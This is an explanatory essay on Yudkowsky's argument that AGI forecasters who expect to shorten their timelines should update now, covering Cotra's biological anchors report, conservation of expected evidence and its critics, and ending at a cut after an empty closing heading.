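# Yudkowsky's argument that forecasters who expect to shorten their AGI timelines should update now

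## What is the dispute about, and where does the argument come from?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, argues that forecasters who expect to move their predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier should do so now. He regards a long run of revisions in one direction as a sign of bad reasoning.

AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. Ideally, a timeline gives the probability that AGI will arrive by each date, such as 10% by one year and 50% by another. The probability a person gives to a claim is called a credence. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. People often quote only the median, which can mislead. A forecaster with a median of 2052 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2052 as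 before it, and may still see a meaningful chance of it arriving in the next ten years. When forecasters say their timelines have shortened, they usually mean that their median has moved earlier.

### Cotra's 2020 report

Much of the dispute concerns one timeline, by Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, an AI safety podcast host, she defined this more precisely as the world economy doubling about every two and a half years, instead of the current twenty-five or so. Transformative AI is a slightly looser standard than AGI, because a system could speed up growth that much and still lack some human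 abilities.

Her method starts from the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a human brain performs somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, with a central figure of 10¹⁵. The reasoning behind that figure is simple: the brain has up to about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of roughly one arithmetic operation. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because engineers tend to build less efficient things than evolution does. (She compared cameras with eyes.)

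That is the cost of running such a model. Training it, the process in which a neural network adjusts itself over a huge number of examples, costs far more. Cotra estimated the training cost with this formula:

training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Someone playing a slot machine gets that feedback in a second, while someone founding a company may wait ten years. The term in brackets is the number of such horizons the model must train on. It grows with P, the number of adjustable values in the network. Cotra based K and α on theory and earlier training runs. She was most uncertain about H and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, so she ran the calculation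 for short, medium and long horizons.

She also estimated the same quantity in three quite different ways, which gave her six "biological anchors" in all. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives round figures for each anchor and the weight Cotra placed on it in his review *Biological Anchors* (2022).

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
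| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has room for | 10³³ | 10% |
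| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems have ever performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second multiplied by the roughly one billion seconds of childhood and adolescence. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations per second per animal. The weights add up to 90%, and according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra's own central estimates for the neural network anchors range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, somewhat higher than Alexander's. She told Filan that her full range of answers spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

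To turn an amount of computation into a date, Cotra projected three trends:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Measurements on image recognition had shown a faster rate, a halving every sixteen months, but she expected progress on a harder and less familiar problem to be slower.
- **Hardware.** In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and she expected the price to halve roughly every two and a half years.
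- **Spending.** She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and the sum that somebody would pay to double every two years after that.

In this model, transformative AI becomes likely when the rising budget for a training run covers its falling cost. At 2020 prices, a run using the medium-horizon figure of 10³³ operations would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. If improvements in algorithms and hardware each halve that cost every two and a half years, it drops to about $150 billion by 2040, when the projected budget is about $180 billion. The overall forecast is later than this because Cotra's own estimates were higher than these round numbers and she gave some weight to much more expensive routes.

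Her combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Other accounts of the report differ by a few years. Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her results as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The two medians most often quoted are 2052, which came from the model, and 2050, which Cotra gave as her overall view. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post about a later forecasting tournament, puts the model's probability at about 46% by 2050, which is consistent with a median shortly afterwards.

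Other forecasts of the period gave similar dates. The median on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was also 2052 when Alexander wrote, although some of those users may have read Cotra's report. A survey of 352 AI experts conducted before her report gave a median of 2062 for machines that outperform humans at all tasks.

### Why the funder's reliance on it mattered

Cotra announced the report as a draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to spread it widely, because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". But Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, by Alexander's estimate, so even an informal document could influence a lot of funding. Alexander later called the report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s" in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

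Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy most needed to know whether transformative AI had a real chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within ten to twenty years. If it did, the organisation would put more money into AI risk relative to other causes, and could make more specific bets, because it could guess which companies would build the technology and with what sort of system. If arrival looked more like forty to eighty years away, slower projects would become more appealing, such as working with high school students or teaching a whole generation the principles of careful reasoning. The people to talk to would then be the parents of future AI researchers rather than current researchers and doctoral students. A forecast whose date was predictably too late would therefore have pushed money towards work that takes too long to have an effect.

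Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, had already written that, on the arguments, the report seemed more likely to place transformative AI too late than too early. He thought it hard to rule out that ingenuity would find a much cheaper route than brute-force training. Yet his own best guesses stayed close to the report's, because he also had an intuitive preference for caution in such estimates. Weighing an argument against a general distrust of bold claims is defensible, but it is very close to what Yudkowsky objects to, which is naming the probable direction of an error and leaving the date unchanged.

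### The 2007 essay

The principle behind the objection is much older than Cotra's report. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky 2007) begins with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. Spee had noticed that the accusers treated everything as proof of guilt. A wicked life showed that a woman was guilty, but so did a good one, since they said witches take care to appear virtuous. Fear in prison counted against her, and so did calm. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one half of each pair and might have found it persuasive, but Spee heard both because he had sat with many of the accused.

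Yudkowsky's point is that the accusers were making an error in probability, on top of being unfair. Let H be a hypothesis (the woman is a witch) and E a piece of evidence (she has led a good life). Either E holds or it does not, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives the rule:

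P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

Here P(H|E) is the credence a person should have in H after learning E. The right-hand side is the average of the two credences they might end up with, weighted by the chance of each. Under the rule, this average must equal their current credence. If learning E would raise their credence in H, learning that E is false must lower it. For example, if a court counts a virtuous life as evidence of witchcraft, it must count a wicked life as evidence of innocence.

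Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% credence to the claim that AGI will arrive by 2050, and is waiting for the result of an experiment. She thinks it 80% likely to succeed, and success would raise her credence to 55%. Failure must then lower it to 30%:

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.50

If she says that failure would leave her at 50%, her numbers are inconsistent, because the average of her possible future credences would be 54% while her credence today is 50%. The example also illustrates a point Yudkowsky makes in the essay, that a likely small move in one direction balances an unlikely large move in the other. A person who is already confident becomes only slightly more confident when a prediction comes true, but much less confident when it fails.

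Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can plan an investigation that they expect, on average, to raise their confidence in a fixed claim. People can look for evidence that tests a theory, but not for evidence they already know will confirm it.

Yudkowsky coined the name "conservation of expected evidence", but the mathematics is standard. Probability textbooks call it the law of iterated expectations, or the law of total expectation. Under this law, averaging a quantity within each possible case, and then averaging the results weighted by each case's probability, gives the overall average. In Yudkowsky's version, the quantity is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, so its average is the probability of H. Nobody in the AGI dispute needs to contest the theorem. The essay does not mention AI, and its examples concern witches, wartime sabotage and the existence of God.

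### From the essay to the remarks of 2022

The argument about timelines draws on three texts written over fifteen years. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* dates from August 2007. Some references give 2008, but a post of 14 August 2007 already links to it.

In December 2021 Yudkowsky replied to Cotra's report with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and a character called "OpenPhil". He mainly argues that biological quantities are almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He also says, as a separate opinion, that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late. He gives few numbers for his own view, though Alexander mentions a not entirely serious bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds on 2030.

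The dialogue's main text never names the 2007 rule, though readers often treat the dialogue as an application of it. The dialogue is also absent from the list of linking posts beneath *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the rationality forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky comes closest to naming the rule after the OpenPhil character calls him predictable, when he says of his own beliefs, "if I'd predicted I'd update from hearing your argument, I would've updated already". Elsewhere he complains that he has had little luck teaching people about "predictable directional updates", meaning changes of mind whose direction they could work out before learning the details.

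Yudkowsky made the general charge against forecasters who keep shortening their timelines in two short public remarks about Metaculus in spring 2022. The remarks survive in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a critical post by the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022), and in the comments beneath it, where Yudkowsky supplied the dates. On 18 April, after the site's forecast for AGI had moved about five years closer, he described other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and asked what the same forecast would look like in three more years. He returned to the subject on 12 May, when the forecast had moved closer by about the same amount again.

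## Why did Yudkowsky say the 2020 forecast was predictably too late?

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue in which a character called Eliezer speaks for him. Eliezer argues with an imaginary Hans Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report in 2020. Another character, Humbali, keeps interrupting to demand more humility. Moravec is a real roboticist and Open Philanthropy a real organisation, but their lines are Yudkowsky's guesses at what they would say.

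Put in order, his reasoning about Cotra's date runs like this:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they would need at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can extrapolate the hardware. They have no good measure of the knowledge, and almost no idea how much hardware each level of knowledge would require.
3. Biology cannot fill that gap, because brains and evolution use computation very differently from the way an AGI will.
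4. People rarely lose knowledge, so the cheapest known way to build AGI gets cheaper over time.
5. An estimate based on today's cheapest known method is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.
6. A date calculated from that estimate is more likely to be too late than too early.

Yudkowsky has trouble maintaining both of his objections to Cotra's date, because steps 1 to 3 are reasons to ignore it altogether and steps 4 to 6 are reasons to think it is too late.

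### Why hardware alone gives no date

Yudkowsky pictures a graph with two lines, one for the hardware available, which rises every year, and one for the hardware needed for AGI, which falls as people learn more. AGI becomes possible where the lines cross. Forecasters can estimate the rising line fairly well but not the falling one, so they cannot predict when the lines will cross. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

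His main historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec used the retina's computation to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In an imagined exchange, Moravec says that even an error of a factor of a thousand would move his date by only ten years, because hardware improves so fast. Eliezer replies that the figure is irrelevant, however precise, because it describes what evolution needed, and engineers with a given amount of knowledge might need far more or far less.

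He then compares computation with energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks people see that this would be absurd only because they know how differently cells and chips use energy. If they knew as much about how brains and AGIs use computation, he argues, they would find comparing the two by computation equally useless. He adds that he has sometimes studied a subject and then realised he should have foreseen that "learning almost any specific fact would move my opinions in that same direction". The remark fits the 2007 rule, but it concerns how much the biological comparison is worth and gives no reason to expect AGI sooner.

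Karnofsky, whom Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*, answers that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and begun to recognise images and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. AI's progress has followed computation in much this way, but not power. This is a good reply to the claim that biology is useless to forecasters, since a comparison can be useful even when the two things work differently, but it does not show that AGI will arrive when computers reach any particular biological figure.

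### Why a cost estimate might be predictably too high

The unnamed person on the internet adds up all the computation that animal brains performed before modern humans appeared, gets about 10⁴³ operations (Yudkowsky admits he has forgotten the exact figure), and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the number at the time as absurdly large. Re-running evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so anyone who learned something about designing minds would find a method that needed less computation. Yudkowsky claims only to have known that such a method must exist. He did not foresee that it would be gradient descent, now the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's values to reduce its errors.

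He applies the same reasoning to Cotra, arguing that "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Her main estimates treat AGI as a brain-sized network trained by gradient descent, and thirty years is long enough for researchers to find something better. One example he gives is "mixture-of-experts", a technique for training smaller networks and combining them, though he says he does not expect it to matter.

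In Cotra's forecast, trends in algorithms, hardware and spending together increase the effective compute available about tenfold roughly every two and a half years, at least until spending growth slows. Overestimating the compute required by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the forecast date about eight years too late.

OpenPhil objects that the model already allows for better algorithms, which is a serious problem for Yudkowsky. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years, so he has to show that it will fall faster than that. The fact that knowledge grows doesn't show this, though it would have been enough to show that her date was too late if she had assumed that methods would never improve.

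Yudkowsky argues from past progress that the forecast was predictably too late. He calculates that, at Cotra's rate of improvement, AI methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods could then have matched any 2021 AI system with fifty times the computing power it used, which he finds absurd. Cotra replied in the comments that she had defined the computing power required differently, as what a large team with unlimited money would need if it could first spend a few years developing its methods. She thought that such a team could have matched the Go program AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation.

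Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, offered evidence from chess. He found that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about fifty times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over a thousand times. By this measure, hardware matters much more. But he noted that no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the old software up to 2015 standards. Better methods can therefore seem to offer only a modest saving on a goal people have already reached, yet be indispensable for reaching a new one. AGI is a new goal, so this favours Yudkowsky's view that a steady halving understates what new methods can do.

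Yudkowsky's remark that he "would've updated already" also comes from this argument about the past. In the dialogue, OpenPhil insists that the model fits history well, but Yudkowsky replaces the explanation with a note that he cannot predict what they will say. Eliezer says he is unconvinced anyway, OpenPhil calls that predictable, and Eliezer answers with the remark. He is defending the consistency of his own beliefs, not accusing Cotra of putting off a revision.

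### Platt's law and the dates that kept receding

Yudkowsky also accuses Cotra of obeying Platt's law, which says that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Her overall median, published in 2020, was 2050, exactly thirty years later. He credits the quip to the writer Charles Platt and traces it through a 1993 speech by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. But Vinge attributed a different remark to Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims "for the last thirty years". Platt's complaint was about how long they had been wrong, not that they always chose the same interval.

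The forecasts in the dialogue fit the law only loosely.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Strong AI around 2010, as Yudkowsky reads him | 22 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 2001 | A $1,000 computer that matches the brain by 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI by 2050 (median) | 30 |

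Even Moravec's date is in dispute. Christiano pointed out that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it in 2030. He thought Moravec was predicting major effects between those dates. Another commenter found a passage in *Mind Children* about human equivalence in forty years, which would mean 2028. On that reading, the predicted date did not get later between Moravec and Kurzweil.

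A larger set of forecasts gives a mixed result. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, fitted a line to forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts. The line implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put AGI more than thirty years away. When he left out every date after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the typical forecast put it 25 years away. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander concludes that forecast dates have moved later by about a year per year since 1960, but that the trend is not clear since 1980.

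A forecast date can keep moving later even if the forecaster is unbiased. Suppose a radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying within thirty years. If it is still intact after ten, it again has an even chance of decaying within the next thirty, so the correct median is now ten years later than before. The forecaster made no mistake, because the 21% chance that the atom would decay in those first ten years balanced the much larger chance that the median would move later.

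Another defence of OpenPhil is that Cotra tried to show in her report that her method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. If so, the method does not follow Platt's law, under which the forecast date moves later as time passes. Yudkowsky dismisses this and suggests that the model's assumptions can be adjusted to produce an answer of thirty years. He has a point, since a test run in 2020 on earlier years is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time. But when Alexander changed several of Cotra's assumptions at once, including the weights on her anchors and the rates of progress, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

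The bigger difficulty is that Platt's law and the argument from growing knowledge imply opposite changes in forecasts. Under Platt's law, a forecaster who says 2050 in 2020 will say 2060 in 2030. But if growing knowledge keeps making AGI easier to build than forecasters expect, their dates should get earlier. Alexander notes that Moravec expected AI too soon, so Yudkowsky is predicting that Cotra will err in the opposite direction from her predecessors.

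Forecasting AGI too early and forecasting it too late can support the same charge only if the charge is that forecasters pick whatever sounds reasonable and ignore the evidence. Someone who always says "thirty years" will be too early while AGI is far off and too late once it is near. Yudkowsky seems to have this in mind when he complains that thirty years still sounded reasonable in 2020, and he predicts in the dialogue that somebody will publish another thirty-year estimate two years before the end of the world. But old forecasts cannot show whether AGI is now far off or near, so he needs separate evidence for that. This charge also differs from the one he made in 2022, which was about forecasters who expect to shorten their timelines, because someone who always says thirty years never shortens theirs.

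### The dilemma and the concession

OpenPhil asks why Eliezer would not have told Moravec in 1988 that engineers were bound to find a method that needed less computation than biology, so AGI would arrive before 2010. That advice would have been wrong. Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight, and recalls that in his youth he had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He now thinks the right response to Moravec's estimate was "I don't know."

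The example shows a gap between steps 4 and 5. New knowledge reduces the computation a method needs only if the method works. Moravec had no working method. He guessed how much computation an unknown one would need, and later research raised that figure because neural networks turned out to need an enormous amount of computation for training before anyone could use them. So Cotra's estimate is predictably too high only if a brain-sized network would become an AGI when trained with roughly the amount of computation she gives.

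OpenPhil turns this into a dilemma. If the method would work, the computing power it needs is a "soft upper bound": AGI will probably need no more than that and may well need less. Cotra's date is then likely to be too late, but her report is still useful. If the method might not work, AGI could need much more computing power than she thinks, and nobody can say that the date is predictably too late. Eliezer has already said that the method probably would not work, because he expects a scaled-up GPT model to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

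He accepts that there is "some justice" in this and now says the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks "from my own model that your timeline distributions happen to be too long". After this concession, his claim that Cotra's date is too late rests on his own model, which he mostly leaves unstated, and no longer on the flaws in her method. He declines to name a median year and says only that his behaviour seems to imply one well before 2050.

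Yudkowsky gives part of his reasoning. If deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks, can produce AGI, it may do so soon. If it can't do so soon, researchers will have decades to find a method that needs less computing power. Either way, he concludes, AGI arrives before 2050. This is a better argument than the one from biology because it doesn't depend on any particular method. But it omits a third possibility, raised by OpenPhil, that deep learning fails and its replacement needs more computing power or takes many decades to find.

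Humbali gives a worse reason for later dates. He says Eliezer might be wrong and should therefore spread his probabilities more widely, which would move his median towards OpenPhil's. Eliezer answers that a distribution with a median 50,000 years away would be even wider, yet it would imply 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Uncertainty alone therefore does not favour later dates or, by the same reasoning, earlier ones.

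Yudkowsky moves his own dates "a little further out" because he has noticed that events usually take longer than he expects. This follows the 2007 rule of correcting for a known error in advance.

### Karnofsky's reply

Shortly before the dialogue appeared, Karnofsky had conceded much of Yudkowsky's argument in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He wrote that Cotra's calculation assumes somebody will train one giant network by brute-force trial and error, which is almost certainly not how transformative AI will come about. He still found the calculation useful because it shows when even this wasteful method becomes affordable. He used it to set rough limits on the probability of transformative AI: at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates between 25% and 75% for 2060.

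In December 2021 he replied to the dialogue, objecting that Yudkowsky was attacking an assumption Cotra had not made. She had written that somebody might find a cheaper route first, which would tend to make her probabilities too low. She had also named delays that could make them too high, such as a shortage of training data or the time needed for testing and regulation. She was unsure which side was stronger, so she treated the result as a central estimate.

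This answers the accusation that she overlooked new methods, but it does not show that the two sides balance. Karnofsky's preference for caution raises a similar question. In his essay, he says he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which would normally mean a probability of 60–65% to him, but he lowered the figure to 50% out of caution. Yudkowsky shifts his dates later to correct an error he has seen himself make, whereas Karnofsky gives no comparable record of past errors to support his own shift.

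Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree most clearly about the soft upper bound. Yudkowsky calls the assumption that Cotra's method would work "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky thinks a slightly modified version is "tentative and probably true", given decades to improve on the GPT design. Commenters disagreed about this too. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, sided with OpenPhil. He thought even Cotra's medium-horizon estimate was a soft upper bound, so her median was too late, but he kept her model and used his own probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a brain-sized network trained with current methods would perform like a brain. Adam Shimi accepted that the compute needed to re-run evolution is a genuine upper bound but thought it was far too large to help predict dates. Karnofsky replied that even this figure implies about a 50% chance of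 transformative AI this century.

### Which steps hold up

Nobody in the exchange disputes that the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, the state of knowledge, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky's claim that biology provides no useful information about how much hardware is needed looks too strong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that growth in computation had been a good guide to AI progress and that no new paradigm had overturned it.

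The claim that growing knowledge keeps reducing the computation needed for AGI has held up better. Alexander found that Cotra's largest error was to expect algorithms to improve much too slowly, and Yudkowsky had predicted an error in that direction. But the improvement came within deep learning, which Yudkowsky had expected to stall.

Someone can infer from growing knowledge that Cotra's date is predictably too late only if they believe her method would work with about as much compute as she estimated. Yudkowsky did not believe this. Karnofsky and Kokotajlo did, so they had a better reason than he had to call her date too late.

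## When does an expected shortening require an update now?

Yudkowsky's general criticism of other forecasters does not depend on the details of Cotra's model. In April 2022 he wrote on Facebook about people who update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and added that a better reasoner makes the same changes six years earlier, "so that your remaining life could be a random epistemic walk". Read literally, this means that a good forecaster can never tell which way her next revision will go. The 2007 rule is weaker, and the difference determines when a forecaster who expects to shorten her timeline must do so now.

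### Direction and size

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% credence to AGI by 2040. She sees an 80% chance of news that would raise it to 45%, and a 20% chance of news that would lower it to 20%. She will probably revise upwards, but the weighted average of her possible future credences is still 40%, so she has no reason to update now. If she moved to 45% in advance, she would be treating the likely news as certain.

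Now suppose that the bad news would leave her at 40%, perhaps because she would explain it away. The average becomes 44%:

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.44

If she trusts both of her later credences, she should move to 44% now. She should not go as high as 45%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the good news never comes. If she instead decides that she was wrong to dismiss the bad news, she can stay at 40%.

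A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A coherent forecaster's credences form a martingale. A random walk whose steps are equally likely to go up or down by the same amount is one kind of martingale, but a credence cannot follow such a walk for long because it has to stay between 0 and 100%.

In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), AI safety researcher Abram Demski lists "you can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction" as an error. His example is someone who already mostly believes a universal law. A single counterexample would destroy her belief, so each day without one must strengthen it slightly. She can therefore be as confident that her credence will rise as she is in the law itself.

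Demski also points out that the opposite of seeing some evidence is not seeing it. If a breakthrough this year would raise an AGI forecaster's credence in short timelines, a year without one has to lower it, even if no experiment fails and nobody announces that progress has stopped.

### Why medians can fall predictably

Forecasters mostly publish medians, and the rule that current credences must equal expected future credences does not hold a median fixed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in either 2035 or 2075, and gives 45% to 2035 and 55% to 2075. She sees an 80% chance of news that raises her credence in 2035 to 51%, and a 20% chance of news that cuts it to 21%. Her expected credence in 2035 is still 45%, but her median has an 80% chance of moving from 2075 to 2035.

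| | Now | After news of faster progress (80%) | After news of slower progress (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in 2035 | 45% | 51% | 21% | 45% |
| Mean date | 2057 | about 2055 | about 2067 | 2057 |
| Median date | 2075 | 2035 | 2075 | 2043 |

Her beliefs are coherent even though her median will probably fall by forty years and cannot rise. The drop would be this large because a rise of six percentage points would take her probability of AGI by 2035 past 50%. If she announced a median of 2035 today, she would be claiming at least a 50% chance of AGI by then, which she does not believe. Real timelines spread their probability over many dates, so their medians move more smoothly, but they can also be more likely to move in one direction than the other.

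A forecaster can therefore consistently say "my median will probably get earlier", but not "AGI will probably arrive before my median". If she believes the second claim, the date she published is not her median, and she should change it now. Karnofsky's comment that Cotra's report was more likely to be too late than too early is a problem for him only if he meant that AI would probably arrive before the report's median. In that case, his own median should have been earlier than the report's.

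The mean date does obey the rule, but many timelines have no usable mean because they include some chance that AGI never arrives. A better way to check whether a forecaster is coherent is to track the probability she assigns to AGI arriving by a fixed date, such as 2040.

### Lewis's reply

Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, replied to Yudkowsky's remark in 2022. He argued that good forecasters commonly make steady revisions in one direction, because the possible revisions are often skewed, like those of the forecaster who starts at 40%.

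Questions with deadlines are the simplest case. A commenter on *is metaculus slow to update*, a post that looks for momentum in the site's forecasts, imagines rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at about 65%. If no zero appears, it falls to 61% after one day, 41% after five and 10% after nine. Anyone who watched only the games without a zero would see the forecast fall every day and might think the forecaster was slow to update.

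Deadlines cannot justify shortening timelines, though, because the passing of time alone makes the forecast date later, as with the radioactive atom. Another commenter's example of a takeover is a better parallel. A company's shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200 a share. The price jumps to about $170, since the deal might collapse, and then rises gradually to $200 as the closing date approaches. Similarly, a forecaster who has kept some probability that deep learning will stall will shorten her timeline gradually as it keeps advancing.

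Lewis thinks skew occurs well beyond such cases. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed with that forecast would expect the next piece of evidence to favour Macron, since it would probably reflect whatever was making him the favourite. In Lewis's illustration, favourable evidence raises the forecast to 63% and unfavourable evidence lowers it to 54%. These numbers are coherent if favourable evidence is twice as likely as unfavourable evidence. A forecaster who is right about Macron will then usually raise her credence in small steps.

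This example is of limited use for AGI timelines because it concerns someone who already favours one side. A forecaster always gives a 50% probability to AGI arriving before her median date, so she needs some other reason, such as the possible wall, to expect that probability to rise.

Lewis also questions whether getting ahead of the crowd is a sign of skill. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards the forecaster on those nine, so he appears to have anticipated the crowd. But his Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180 (lower is better). His larger error on the event that didn't happen outweighs his smaller errors on the other nine.

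Hindsight makes this harder to judge. If AGI does arrive early, even a coherent forecaster will probably have raised her credence in early arrival along the way, and her revisions will look like a steady trend in retrospect. But the 2007 rule concerns what she could have predicted at the time from what she knew. Someone with better information might have predicted her revisions even if she made no error.

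One reader answered Lewis that a steady trend is still some evidence that forecasters update too slowly, because slow forecasters produce such trends more often than coherent ones do. He guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were slow than if they were coherent, and admitted that he had made the figure up. Someone who had put the chance that they were slow at one in three should then raise it to one in two. This seems the right way to treat a run of shortened timelines, but it supports much less certainty than Yudkowsky expressed.

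### How far a coherent forecaster can expect to move

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith makes the same correction as Demski and Lewis and adds a limit on how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A coherent person can give at most a 1/x chance to her credence being multiplied by x, so at most 50% to its doubling and 10% to its rising tenfold. If she gave a 60% chance to its doubling, the average of her future credences would be at least 1.2 times today's, even if it fell to zero in every other case.

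This limit also applies to medians, because a median reaches a given date only when the credence in arrival by that date reaches 50%. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Anyone who coherently held that view could give at most a 20% chance that their median would ever move to 2031. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance that her median will one day be 2040 or earlier must already give at least a 35% chance of arrival by 2040. If she gives only 20%, she should update now.

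Carlsmith applied the limit to his own estimates. In 2021 he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. He soon realised that he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant once he faced machines that could outdo humans at science and strategy. Not long afterwards he more than doubled his 5% estimate, though in 2021 he should have given himself less than a 50% chance of doing so.

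He thinks his mistake was to let a distant prospect feel unreal. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 42%. If she goes by how she feels now instead, she may say 10%, then raise her estimate sharply when the model turns out as she predicted. A forecaster would make the same mistake with timelines if she expected a striking new model next year and knew that seeing it would shorten her timeline, but didn't change her date until then.

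Carlsmith also says that a person should usually expect to move towards what she already thinks is true. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should therefore expect to worry less as evidence comes in, and constantly growing worry is a warning sign. But he gives an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. A mile on, they will probably find no sign saying "No waterfall", and the risk will rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. The rise is predictable but small. If they jump to 50% on finding no sign, their earlier estimate was not really 8%.

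### When the later opinion deserves trust

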